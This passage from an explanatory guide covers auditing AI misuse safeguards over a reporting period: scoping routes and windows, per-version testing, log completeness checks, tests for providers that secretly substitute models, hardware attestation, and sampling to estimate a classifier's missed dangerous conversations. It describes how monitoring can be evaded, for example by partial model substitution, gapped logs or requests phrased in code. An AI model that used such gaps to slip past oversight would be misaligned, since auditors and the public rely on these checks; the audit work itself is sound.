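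The company also has to decide whether the audit covers its suppliers, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or an outside firm that reviews escalations. ISAE 3402, the international standard for reports on outsourced services, lets a company include a supplier's controls or carve them out. If it carves them out, the auditor still examines how the company monitors the supplier. In the example, the partner's software passes messages to the company's servers, and the audit begins when they arrive. If that software shortened long messages, the classifier might never receive the dangerous part, so the company also needs to check what the partner sends. Anthropic wrote an internal explanation for its own ASL-3 safeguards in partners' environments but did not publish it for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can't judge this part of the scope.

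### How long the window should be

The 180-day window in the example includes 26 regression tests, whereas a 30-day window would include four or five. An auditor who finds that staff ran all four tests in a month learns little about what happens during holidays, resignations and hurried launches. Some controls may not occur in a short window, and even 180 days has only about a 50% chance of including a yearly reassessment like Anthropic's. A longer window also makes it harder for the company to choose a quiet period or to behave well only while the auditor is looking.

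But a longer window makes the evidence older. If the auditor reports 60 days after the window closes, the earliest events are 240 days old with a 180-day window and 425 days old with a one-year window. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July, and thezvi commented in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a gap of that length between the cutoff and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

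The same percentage also permits a longer failure in a longer window. If traffic is steady, a 99.9% claim allows the classifier to be off for 4.3 hours in 180 days and almost nine hours in a year. The company can add a second limit, such as no outage longer than one hour.

The reporting window also needs a rule for events that begin near its end. If the classifier escalates a conversation on the evening of day 180, the reviewer has until the evening of day 181, after the window closes. The simplest rule is to assign each event to the day it began and follow it to its deadline, so the auditor still tests this escalation. The next window should start on day 181, because the company could save risky changes for a gap between windows.

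A 180-day window is a reasonable compromise for the example service. It is long enough to show whether people keep up a weekly routine, and short enough that a reader may still be using some of what the auditor examined.

### Several versions in one window

A company may replace its model more than once in 180 days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May. System cards for Sonnet 5 and for Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, followed on 30 June and 24 July, making three models in 57 days. Safeguards change as well. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers for rewards between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and the comparison covered three generations of production classifiers.

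An average over several versions can hide a bad one. Suppose the example company replaces its chat model on day 121. The new model phrases its replies differently, and the classifier, which reads replies as well as requests, now recognises 88% of dangerous conversations instead of 99%. If dangerous conversations arrive at a steady rate, average recall over the 180 days is 95.3%, so the company meets its 95% claim. But the version in use when people read the audit report misses 12% of dangerous conversations.

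The auditor should test and report recall separately for each version, meaning any deployed configuration that could give different results, even if the model's name hasn't changed. Companies often introduce a new model gradually and run it alongside the old one, so dates alone may not separate the versions, and the classifier's log has to record the version for each conversation. The approvals of threshold changes can stay in one group, because the same manager follows the same rule whichever model is running.

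Reporting results separately for each version means examining more conversations, since each version needs enough of them to support a conclusion. A version that ran for only three days may have too few. The auditor should then report it as untested rather than assume it worked like the previous version.

### Matching the frequency of checks to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Repeating the whole audit after every release would not work. They very loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months costs about $1 million or more. Anthropic's three releases in the summer of 2026 came 33 and 24 days apart, so an auditor who started again each time would never finish.

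They suggest examining the parts that change slowly once or twice a year. In the example, the half-yearly audit would cover who may approve a threshold change and how the review team works. A new chat model or access route would trigger a review within days, to see whether the company applied its controls and made sound decisions about the risk. An automated monitor would raise an alert if the number of classifier checks on any route differed from the number of conversations, or if the live threshold differed from the approved one. At the end of the window, the auditor would test whether the monitor had run and whether anyone had answered its alerts.

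Gomez and colleagues reach a similar ranking by asking how quickly assurance loses its value. They rate the loss as fastest for conclusions about a model and its classifiers, because new jailbreaks can appear even when the company changes nothing. Conclusions about logging and access controls last longer, and conclusions about governance last longest, although a company could quickly abolish its safety committee. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements. Brundage and colleagues accept that the possible harm and the auditor's uncertainty matter as well as the speed of the loss.

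Someone still has to decide which changes should lead to a review, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require one. The example company can avoid some arguments by stating in advance that any new model, classifier, threshold or access route will lead to a review.

### Spotting what the scope leaves out

Audit scoping typically fails when the list of routes or the dates leave out the weak spot. In 2025, Anthropic described its ASL-3 classifiers as "consistent across environments" in a table row about third-party environments. An auditor could have checked every cloud partner and agreed. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April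 2026. Anthropic reported that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

Even a careful audit of public products would have missed this gap. An audit of every platform would also have missed it if the reporting window began in May 2026, after the gap had ended. Reviews after each change would not have helped much, because the classifiers had been absent since Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. The auditor would have needed to list every place where the models ran and then check for classifier records from each one.

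To look for such gaps, a reader can compare the routes in an audit report with the products listed on the company's website, in its developer documentation and in cloud companies' catalogues. Words such as "public", "consumer" and "production" often narrow the scope, so the reader should check what they exclude. If the report gives the number of conversations on each route, the reader can compare the total with the company's usage figures. In the example, an audit of only the main app would cover 9.8 million of the 10 million conversations and miss 200,000, including all those on the partner interface.

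The dates of the reporting window deserve the same attention as the claims and controls. A window needs an explanation if it opens just after a known incident, closes just before a major launch, or leaves a gap after last year's window.

Outsiders will not notice some omissions, since few would have thought to ask about a platform for contractors. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list what they excluded and say whether they lacked the resources, it did not apply or the company denied access. Denied access should worry a reader most. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected, so a contract that forbids adding routes to the agreed list is itself a warning sign.

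## Gathering evidence that a safeguard operated

After the company and the auditor have agreed on the claims, controls and reporting window, the auditor has to find out what happened between day 1 and day 180. Most of those events are over by the time anyone examines them, so the auditor relies partly on people's memories but mostly on the records the service kept.

### Four ways to test a control

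The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry (asking people), observation (watching them work), inspection (reading the records) and re-performance (independently carrying out the control again). An auditor could use all four on the example company's rule that a manager must approve every change to the classifier's threshold.

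The auditor can ask the head of safety policy whether she approves every change. She may honestly say yes because she never heard about a change an engineer made without her approval. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. Watching her approve a change shows that she understands the procedure, but people take more care when an auditor is watching. Reading the change tickets covers all 180 days of the audit period but misses any change made without a ticket.

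The auditor re-performs the control using the classifier's log, which shows each conversation's score and whether the classifier stopped it. Suppose the approved threshold requires the classifier to stop every conversation that scores 0.80 or more. If conversations scoring 0.82 start to pass on day 60, the live threshold no longer matches the approved one. A computer can check all 10 million conversations this way, so the auditor doesn't need a sample.

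An engineer who skips the approval for a change will probably skip the ticket too, so every ticket on file may be properly signed even if some changes were never approved. The auditor should therefore start from the live system and look for a ticket matching each change.

Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, following one case through the whole process. Here the auditor might follow one escalated conversation from its arrival through the classifier's score and the reviewer's decision to the final reply, asking staff at each step what they would do if something went wrong. One case can't show that the controls worked for 180 days, but it can show that the company isn't keeping a record the auditor will need. The walkthrough is most useful in the first week, when the company can still start keeping that record.

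### Why auditors rarely retest an ordinary program

A payroll program multiplies hours by the hourly rate the same way for every employee, so an auditor who has checked one ordinary payslip and one with overtime learns little from checking 5,000 more, as long as nobody changes the program. A clerk doing the same calculations could make a mistake on any payslip, so the auditor would need to check many more of them.

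Appendix B of the PCAOB's AS 2201 extends this reasoning from one year to the next and calls the approach benchmarking. The auditor tests a fully automated control once and treats the result as a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude without repeating the test that the control still works, provided the auditor verifies that it has not changed since the baseline. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them.

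The program may also depend on other data, such as a correct table of rates for a program that calculates interest. Auditors have to renew the baseline from time to time, partly because the business may change even if the program doesn't. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts stops being effective when negative amounts appear.

ISAE 3402 does not let auditors reduce testing in one period because they tested the program in an earlier one. Within a single period, however, an auditor could still test a program once and verify that it stayed the same until day 180.

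### Why benchmarking fails for generative models

Part of an AI safeguard is ordinary code that sends each conversation to the classifier and compares the score with the threshold. This code follows fixed rules, so an auditor can test it a few times on each route and then check for changes. This needs some care on a large service, where a fault may affect only some of the servers.

One correct payslip is good evidence about the payroll formula, but the chat model itself can refuse a request and then answer the same request a minute later. One refusal therefore shows only that the model sometimes refuses.

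The ways to ask for help with a pathogen are too varied for anyone to list, unlike the kinds of payslip a company issues. People can ask in another language, in code, or a little at a time over 40 messages. Even a classifier that always gives the same text the same score can fail on a wording that no one has tested. Requests that undermine a baseline, as negative amounts do in payroll, can therefore arrive on any day, even if the company has changed nothing.

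The model's behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the earlier messages, the tools and the version in use. In the example, the new chat model on day 121 lowers the classifier's recall, although the classifier itself has not changed. An auditor who asked only whether the classifier had changed might therefore reuse an earlier result that was no longer true.

Benchmarking results can support the claim that the classifier ran, if they are consistent with the logs, but not the claim that it caught at least 95% of dangerous conversations.

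### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What it can prove | How it can mislead | How to check that it is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration history | Which model, system prompt, classifier and threshold the company intended to run, and when | A change may have reached only some servers | Compare it with the versions logged for individual conversations and with settings copied from live servers |
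| Routing logs | Which route and server handled a conversation | An entry may show that a request left for the classifier, but not that the classifier answered in time | Match conversation numbers with billing records and the partner's own records |
| Classifier scores and thresholds in force | That the classifier ran and the service applied the threshold | A low score may be wrong, or a fault may have filled in a default score | Match every conversation with a score, and look for gaps and long runs of identical scores |
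| Refusals | That the model declined particular requests | A reply may begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous answer | Read some replies that have no refusal label |
| Escalations | That uncertain cases went to reviewers, and when | A fall may mean fewer attempts or a weaker classifier | Work out from the scores which cases should have gone to a reviewer |
| Reviewer decisions | Who decided each case, when and how | Staff may close cases without reading them | Match each escalation with a decision and with the time someone opened the file |
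| Suspensions | That the company closed an account | The same person may have opened another account | Compare decisions to suspend with later activity on those accounts |
| Incident register | Which failures the company noticed and how it responded | An empty register may mean that nobody was looking | Compare it with complaints, automated alerts and repair tickets |

A log can have an entry for every conversation and still be wrong. Suppose that when the classifier takes too long to return a score, the serving software records a zero and lets the conversation through. An auditor who only counts entries will find 100% coverage, but a sudden rise in scores of exactly zero would reveal the fault. Similarly, every case may have a decision within 24 hours even though a reviewer closed 400 of them in ten minutes, spending an average of 1.5 seconds on each.

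Checking completeness is a basic duty in ordinary audits. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them, and must evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough. Accounting firms still get this wrong with ordinary business records. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists such tests among the common areas where inspectors found deficient work in 2021 and 2022.

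An auditor needs to match log entries to individual conversations, because the totals can agree even when some conversations have no entry. Suppose the serving system counts 200,000 conversations on the partner interface and the classifier's log has 200,000 entries for that route. The auditor matches the two records by conversation number and finds that 3,000 entries are duplicates, which the software wrote when it retried a request, and that 3,000 conversations have no entry. Coverage on that route is therefore 98.5%, below the 99.9% the company claimed.

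Both counts come from the company, and a fault could remove the same conversations from both. The auditor can get a separate count from the partner's record of the messages it sent. If the company supplies that record, AS 1105 requires the auditor to evaluate its reliability too, so it is simpler to ask the partner for it directly.

The company could also alter or delete entries later. To guard against this, it can send the auditor a hash of each day's log, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any edit to the file will almost certainly change the code. The auditor recalculates the hashes at the end of the window. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the log since the company sent the hash, but not that the log included every conversation.

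### Why a log of blocked requests is not enough

Suppose two services each blocked 950 dangerous requests in six months. The first received 1,000 such requests and the second received 10,000. The first service's recall is 95% and the second's is 9.5%, but an auditor who sees only their logs of blocked requests can't tell them apart.

Trends in the number of blocks are equally ambiguous. If blocks fall by half after a threshold change, the classifier may be missing more dangerous requests, attackers may have given up, or the classifier may be blocking fewer harmless requests, such as those from biology students. Reviewers' decisions help check the last explanation because they show how many escalated conversations were harmless, but reviewers never see the conversations the classifier let through.

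Under PCAOB rules, an auditor may not infer that a financial control is effective because other audit work found no errors in the accounts, and must test the control directly. An AI company's empty incident register is even weaker evidence that its safeguards work, because someone who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has no reason to report it. The auditor therefore needs a log of every conversation, including those the classifier allowed, and has to read a sample of the allowed conversations to estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

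### When the evidence no longer exists

If the example company deletes the text of conversations after 30 days, an auditor who arrives on day 181 can read only the text from days 151 to 180, about 1.7 million of the 10 million conversations. The new chat model replaced the old one on day 121, so the auditor can't read any conversations with the old model.

Deletion can also hinder the company's own investigations. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which a company purged key data under its standard retention rules before anyone had investigated an incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. This would help the company study the attacks it noticed, but it would still delete dangerous conversations that nobody had flagged.

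Privacy is a good reason to delete conversations, and some customers may insist on it. A hospital, for instance, might sign a contract only if the developer keeps none of its patients' messages. The auditor can use several substitutes for the full text, but each has drawbacks.

| Substitute | What the auditor can still do | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries without the text | Check that the classifier ran and that reviewers met their deadlines | Any way to judge whether a conversation was dangerous |
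| A sample drawn every week, before deletion | Read conversations from the whole window | The chance to go back for more when a problem comes to light |
| Text with names and other details removed | Judge most conversations | Details that might have shown the request to be dangerous |
| Full text in a secure room | Read everything that still exists | A copy to check again later |
| Summaries written by software | Learn something about text that no auditor may read | Direct evidence, since the software may miss what the classifier missed |
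| Conversations from customers who consent | Read the full text | Confidence that other customers are similar |

Gomez and colleagues describe secure rooms for sensitive technical material, where the auditor's computer has no outside network connection and the company disables copying and screen capture. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries or analyses for information too sensitive to share directly. If the auditor uses such a summary to look for biology requests that the safeguard missed, someone first needs to test the summarising software on conversations already known to contain or not contain such requests.

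Weekly samples are probably the best remedy for short retention, because the auditor reads real conversations from every part of the audit window. However, the company has to hire the auditor before the window opens, and an auditor who discovers in month five that an attack began in month two can't search the deleted conversations for more examples.

If the partner's contract forbids the company to keep any text, the auditor can still use the log to test whether the classifier checked 99.9% of the partner's conversations, but not whether it caught 95% of the dangerous ones. Seeded tests, which are prepared requests sent through the live service, would provide some evidence of that, but only for the requests the auditor thought of. The auditor can't rely on good results from the main app instead, because attackers may prefer the partner interface.

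If the classifier's log has no entries for days 40 to 42, either the classifier stopped or only the logging did. Bills for the classifier's computing, or reviewers' files on cases escalated on those days, may show that it was running, but they won't show that it checked 99.9% of conversations. The auditor should report those three days as unproven rather than assume that the classifier worked as it did on day 39. In financial audits, the PCAOB requires auditors to give no opinion or withdraw when their work is restricted.

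### Establishing which model answered

The auditor needs to know which model produced each reply, because results for one version may not apply to another. An auditor with access to the company's servers can compare hashes of the model files. Gomez and colleagues suggest this kind of check to confirm that a company deployed the same model it tested for safety. But the auditor has to trust that the company has shown every server, and that the file on the server is the one used to answer customers.

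Outsiders have less evidence. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), they typically see only a fixed user interface and can't control how the service samples its replies or what it logs, so they have to infer the model's identity from the text it produces.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's replies with replies from a trusted copy of the model. In their main simulations, they collected an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts from both sources. Each prompt asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. They then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt and counted the positions at which the two had the same text. From these counts they estimated the distance between the two sources:

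distance = average similarity within the service's replies + average similarity within the trusted copy's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sources run the same model in the same way, replies from different sources are about as similar as replies from one source, and the distance is close to zero. For example, if replies match in an average of 12 positions both within each source and between the two, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If replies from different sources match in only 9 positions, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The researchers repeatedly draw two samples from the trusted copy and measure the distance between them to decide whether a distance is too large to be due to chance.

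The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were watermarked or compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. It detected the mildest compression much less often. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar, even for the most expensive service. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services were among those that passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

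A failed test shows that the replies differ but not why. The provider might have compressed the model, changed a setting or replaced the model. The test also doesn't show whether the safeguards became weaker, since a model can continue Wikipedia passages differently and still refuse dangerous requests just as often.

If a model's files are secret, an auditor can collect replies from the service on day 1 and compare them with later replies. In the example, this would probably reveal the new chat model on day 121. But every legitimate update could also set off the test, so the auditor would have to check each result against the company's change history.

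### Newer tests for substituted models

Several later tests deal with dishonest or careless providers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test to detect whether a provider has compressed, retrained or replaced a model. It also cites research showing that a provider can evade detection by sending only some requests, chosen at random, to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this by estimating the share of substituted requests as well as checking for complete replacement. Its main benchmark includes 16 models.

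*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a test of the model's identity and three more differed substantially from the official model. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than on the official service and sometimes almost twice as high, so safety results from the official service did not reliably apply to these resellers. The researchers treat a match with a different model as evidence that the reseller substituted it, but not as proof. They also warn that an endpoint may pass in one period and fail in the next, so a single identity test provides limited evidence for an audit covering a period of time.

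Honest providers may also differ in their system prompts or in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the test by Gao and colleagues and the rank-based test to allow for these differences. With 200 requests for short replies, neither adapted test detected a provider that answered 10% of the requests with another model.

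*API-TAIL* proposes testing for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs a copy of that model over each reply and measures how much more or less surprising the words are than the model's normal output. The auditor then finds the temperature at which this difference averages close to zero, which removes differences that affect all the replies together, and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The service fails the test if there are more of these than honest settings would explain.

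The method wrongly flagged the 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But the company built the substitution trials by mixing replies from two sources rather than finding providers that had made substitutions. The auditor also needs the claimed model's files, so only an auditor with inside access could use the method on a secret model.

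In one setting with ordinary user requests, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. *API-TAIL* never detected it at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25% substitution with 200 requests. These misses matter for safeguard audits because an honest AI company might leave an old version running on some servers by mistake.

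Some changes to a service's settings are also hard to detect from outside. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of complete model replacements but only 8% of small temperature changes. That suits a customer who only worries about paying for the wrong model. An auditor of safeguards might care about a small temperature change, however, because it could change how often the model refuses. To find it, the auditor would need the company's configuration records.

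### Hardware that vouches for the model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use hardware to prove which model took a test, so that the auditor doesn't have to trust the company's logs. They run the model inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. The process has four main steps:

1. The enclave starts, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the software inside it. This is called attestation.
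2. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement that links it to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
4. When customers later use the model in an enclave, the hardware checks that its hash matches the published one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the request, the model and the test score.

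The last step would be the most valuable in a period audit. If the company saved the signed statement for each reply, the auditor could confirm which model had answered on any of the 180 days. The statements would cover the safeguards only if the enclave also contained the classifier and its threshold. The auditor would still have to check the statements against a full list of conversations, in case a model outside the enclave had answered some customers.

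The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the enclave's memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. It cost about 48 times as much to run, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens compared with $0.12. If the example service's 10 million conversations averaged 1,000 tokens each, the bill would rise from $12,000 to $580,000, even with this small model. The compressed model also did worse on a general knowledge test, answering 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

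Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times the ordinary price, but they had not built such a version. They also noted that these enclaves could not yet span several graphics processors, which would rule out the largest models. Everyone involved must trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. The main alternative is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

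Attestation also can't make a poor test informative. If the auditor's questions are too easy, the hardware will faithfully certify a meaningless score.

### Re-running an old prompt

Suppose that in October an auditor finds a record from June in which the service answered a request with dangerous instructions. The auditor sends the same request again, and the model refuses. The company may have fixed the problem, but the refusal is not evidence that the June record is wrong.

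If an auditor repeats a June request in October, the company may have changed the model, the system prompt, the classifier, the threshold or the tools in the meantime. The original request may also have come after 50 earlier messages, or from an account with special permissions. If the auditor sends only the final message from a new account, the test leaves out much of what produced the original answer. Whether the service now refuses or gives a dangerous answer, the result is evidence about the service in October and does not show what it would have done in June.

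To test the service as it ran in June, the auditor needs the whole configuration deployed then, including the sampling settings, the earlier messages and any saved notes about the user. The company can store these files with their hashes, along with copies of the outputs its tools returned. It can't restore a live website to the state it was in when the model used it, so the auditor can't reproduce some conversations exactly.

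Even with everything restored, a single refusal is weak evidence. If the auditor repeats the request 50 times and gets no dangerous answer, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a dangerous answer on each try is still 5.8%, so the original failure could easily have been real but rare.

A stored classifier is easier to re-run than a chat model if it gives the same text the same score every time. The auditor can feed it the saved text of a past conversation and check whether the score matches the log. A match is evidence that the log is accurate, but both scores may be wrong in the same way. Someone still has to read the conversation and decide whether the classifier should have stopped it.

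## Sampling the records and estimating missed failures

Computers can check some records in full, but nobody can read 10 million conversations, so the auditor has to judge most of them from a sample. About 60 case files may be enough to show that reviewers usually meet their deadline, but showing that the classifier missed very few dangerous conversations can take a sample of 95,000, because such conversations are so rare.

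### Sampling a yes-or-no control

Attribute sampling estimates how often a condition is met, such as a reviewer deciding an escalated case more than 24 hours after it arrived. In this example, the auditor draws a random sample from all escalated cases in the reporting window (the population) and counts the late decisions (the exceptions).

Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of exceptions at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests 5% or less if the sample has to provide most of the evidence, and 10% or more if other tests support it. The auditor also sets an acceptable risk of passing a control whose true exception rate is above the tolerable rate. The standard mentions a risk of 5% to 10%, and a 5% risk corresponds to 95% confidence.

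In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no exceptions in 60 items. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the auditor may accept the control. With two or more exceptions, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover exactly one exception. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one exception 19% of the time, so an auditor who accepts a risk of only 5% to 10% would not accept the control after finding one.

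An auditor who expects a few exceptions needs a larger sample. These are the sizes for 95% confidence:

| Exceptions the plan allows | Items needed if the tolerable rate is 5% | Items needed if the tolerable rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 |

Suppose that reviewers are late in 3% of cases, well within a tolerable rate of 10%. They would pass an audit that samples 29 cases and allows no exceptions only 41% of the time, but would pass one that samples 76 cases and allows three exceptions 81% of the time.

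Population size has almost no effect on these figures unless the population is very small. A sample of 60 case files is about as informative for 200,000 cases as for 2,000. How the auditor chooses the files matters more. Under AS 2315, every item should have a chance of selection, and the auditor should ideally draw from the entire period. The auditor ordinarily counts a missing selected file as an exception, so the company can't improve its result by losing files that show failures.

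### A nine-day outage

Suppose the classifier was off on the partner interface for nine consecutive days out of 180, leaving 5% of that route's traffic unchecked. If the auditor inspects the settings on 25 days chosen at random, the chance of missing all nine is

C(171, 25) / C(180, 25) = 0.25

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from n. With 60 random days, the chance falls to 0.023.

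Checking every seventh day takes only 25 or 26 checks and can't miss the outage, because any seven consecutive days include a check. AS 2315 accepts this kind of regular selection if it starts at a random point. But the checks all fall on the same weekday. If the classifier had instead been off on nine Sundays, perhaps for weekly maintenance, the auditor would miss all nine unless the checks fell on Sundays.

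| Days the auditor checks | Chance of missing nine days in a row | Chance of missing nine Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| 25 random days | 25% | 25% |
| 60 random days | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Every seventh day, from a random start | 0% | 86% |
| One random day in each week | 0% to 12%, depending on when the outage began | 25% |
| All 180 days, from a complete log | 0% | 0% |

If the company kept a complete configuration log, the auditor should check all of it. A computer can check 180 days of settings in minutes, so sampling them would add a risk for no benefit.

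The auditor could also sample conversations and look for ones without a classifier score. A random sample of 60 from the partner interface has a 4.6% chance of missing the outage, compared with 94% for a random sample of 60 from the whole service, because only about one of those 60 would come from the partner interface. The auditor would need to sample about 3,000 conversations from the whole service to lower the chance of missing the outage to 4.6%.

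### Three late reviews in a sample of 60

A computer can find late reviews too, if the recorded times are reliable. But if some reviewers close a case to meet the deadline and read it later, the auditor has to open each file and work out from the notes when the reviewer really decided.

In 60 files, the auditor finds three late reviews. The best estimate of the late rate is 5%, half the tolerable rate of 10%, but the true rate could be considerably higher. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a sample of 60 would contain three or fewer late reviews only 5% of the time:

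(1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 + 1,770p²(1 − p)^58 + 34,220p³(1 − p)^57 = 0.05

The four terms are the chances of finding zero, one, two and three late reviews. The solution is p = 12.4%, so the sample does not show that the late rate is 10% or less. It doesn't show that the control failed either, since the true rate could be below 2%.

If two of the 60 files had been missing, the auditor would ordinarily have had to count them as exceptions, bringing the total to five and the upper limit to about 17%.

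If the auditor opens another 120 files and finds six more late reviews, the total is nine in 180, which is still 5%, but the upper limit falls to about 8.6%. An auditor who keeps adding files until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad controls, because each new batch is another chance to get a lucky result. The auditor should therefore decide before opening the first file whether to allow a second batch and, if so, set a stricter limit.

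AS 2315 also tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of exceptions. If all three late reviews came from one holiday weekend, the company may have had too few reviewers on duty, and the auditor should check every file from that weekend and from other holidays. The auditor judges separately whether the delays are serious enough to affect the audit opinion.

### Dangerous conversations that nobody flagged

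The company's claim that the classifier caught at least 95% of dangerous conversations is much harder to test. Over 180 days, the classifier flagged 20,000 conversations, counting both those it blocked and those it escalated, and left 9,980,000 unflagged. To calculate recall, the auditor needs two numbers:

recall = violations caught / (violations caught + violations missed)

Auditors estimating missed failures have the same problem as people who want to know what share of the relevant documents a search found. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to sample the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately and estimate the number of relevant ones in each group. An auditor can sample flagged and unflagged conversations in the same way to estimate the number of failures in each group.

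Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find that 300 are true violations. Since 30% of 20,000 is 6,000, the classifier caught about 6,000. The reviewers then read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no violations. The simplest estimate is that the classifier missed none and has a recall of 100%. Webber warns that errors in such estimates are particularly serious when the group is large and relevant items are rare, as they are here. By the zero-failure bound, a clean sample of 3,000 still allows a violation rate of about 0.1%, or about 9,970 missed violations among the 9,980,000:

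lowest recall = 6,000 / (6,000 + 9,970) = 38%

The classifier could therefore have missed more violations than it caught, even though the reviewers found nothing.

The classifier caught 6,000 violations, so for its recall to be at least 95%, it can have missed at most 316 (6,000 / 6,316 = 95%). That is one in about 31,600 unflagged conversations. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 95,000 unflagged conversations without finding a violation. At one minute each, this would take almost 1,600 hours.

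These calculations ignore the sampling error in the estimate of 6,000 caught violations. The 95% confidence interval around 300 in 1,000 runs from about 27% to 33%, so the classifier may have caught as few as 5,400 violations or as many as 6,600. With 5,400, the lower bound on recall after 3,000 clean readings would be 35%, and the number of clean readings needed to show 95% recall would rise to about 105,000.

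A classifier that meets the claim can easily fail this test. If its true recall is 97%, it missed 186 violations, and a sample of 95,000 conversations will include at least one 83% of the time. Even at 99% recall, the sample will include at least one 44% of the time. To allow for one missed violation in the sample, an auditor needs to sample about 150,000 conversations.

Sampling is usually easier in legal searches because relevant documents are more common. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, reviewers must read about 38,500 to find that many. In the example service, about 0.06% of conversations are violations, so the same rule would require reading more than 600,000. The rule assumes a recall of around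 50%, which requires the largest sample. A classifier with much higher recall would need a smaller sample, but still far more conversations than most auditors could read.

### Sampling where failures are more likely

An auditor can find missed violations faster by dividing the unflagged conversations into groups, called strata, and sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose the classifier missed 300 violations, 240 of them among the 80,000 unflagged conversations that scored between 0.40 and its threshold of 0.80, and 60 among the other 9.9 million. A random sample of 3,000 from the group near the threshold would contain nine missed violations on average, compared with 0.09 in a sample of the same size from all the unflagged conversations.

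The auditor then has to correct for the heavier sampling near the threshold. Each conversation sampled there represents about 27 others, so nine violations represent about 240. If the auditor also samples 3,000 of the lower-scoring conversations, each represents 3,300. A single violation among the 3,000 would raise the estimate of missed violations from 240 to 3,540 and lower the estimated recall from 96% to 63%.

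Sampling near the threshold shows which failures occur, but the auditor still has to sample elsewhere. If the 3,000 conversations sampled from the lower-scoring group contain no violations, the whole group could still contain almost 9,900, and the auditor can't rule out a recall as low as about 37%. An auditor who claims more than this is assuming that violations with low scores are very rare. But a person who asks for help in code may get past the classifier because the request scores close to zero. The auditor can do better by also scoring the conversations with a second, unrelated model and sampling heavily wherever either score is high.

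Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that an item is more likely to enter the sample if it has many views or a high risk score. The system divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, so that oversampling risky items doesn't inflate the result. Even items with very low scores have some chance of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in samples weighted only by views.

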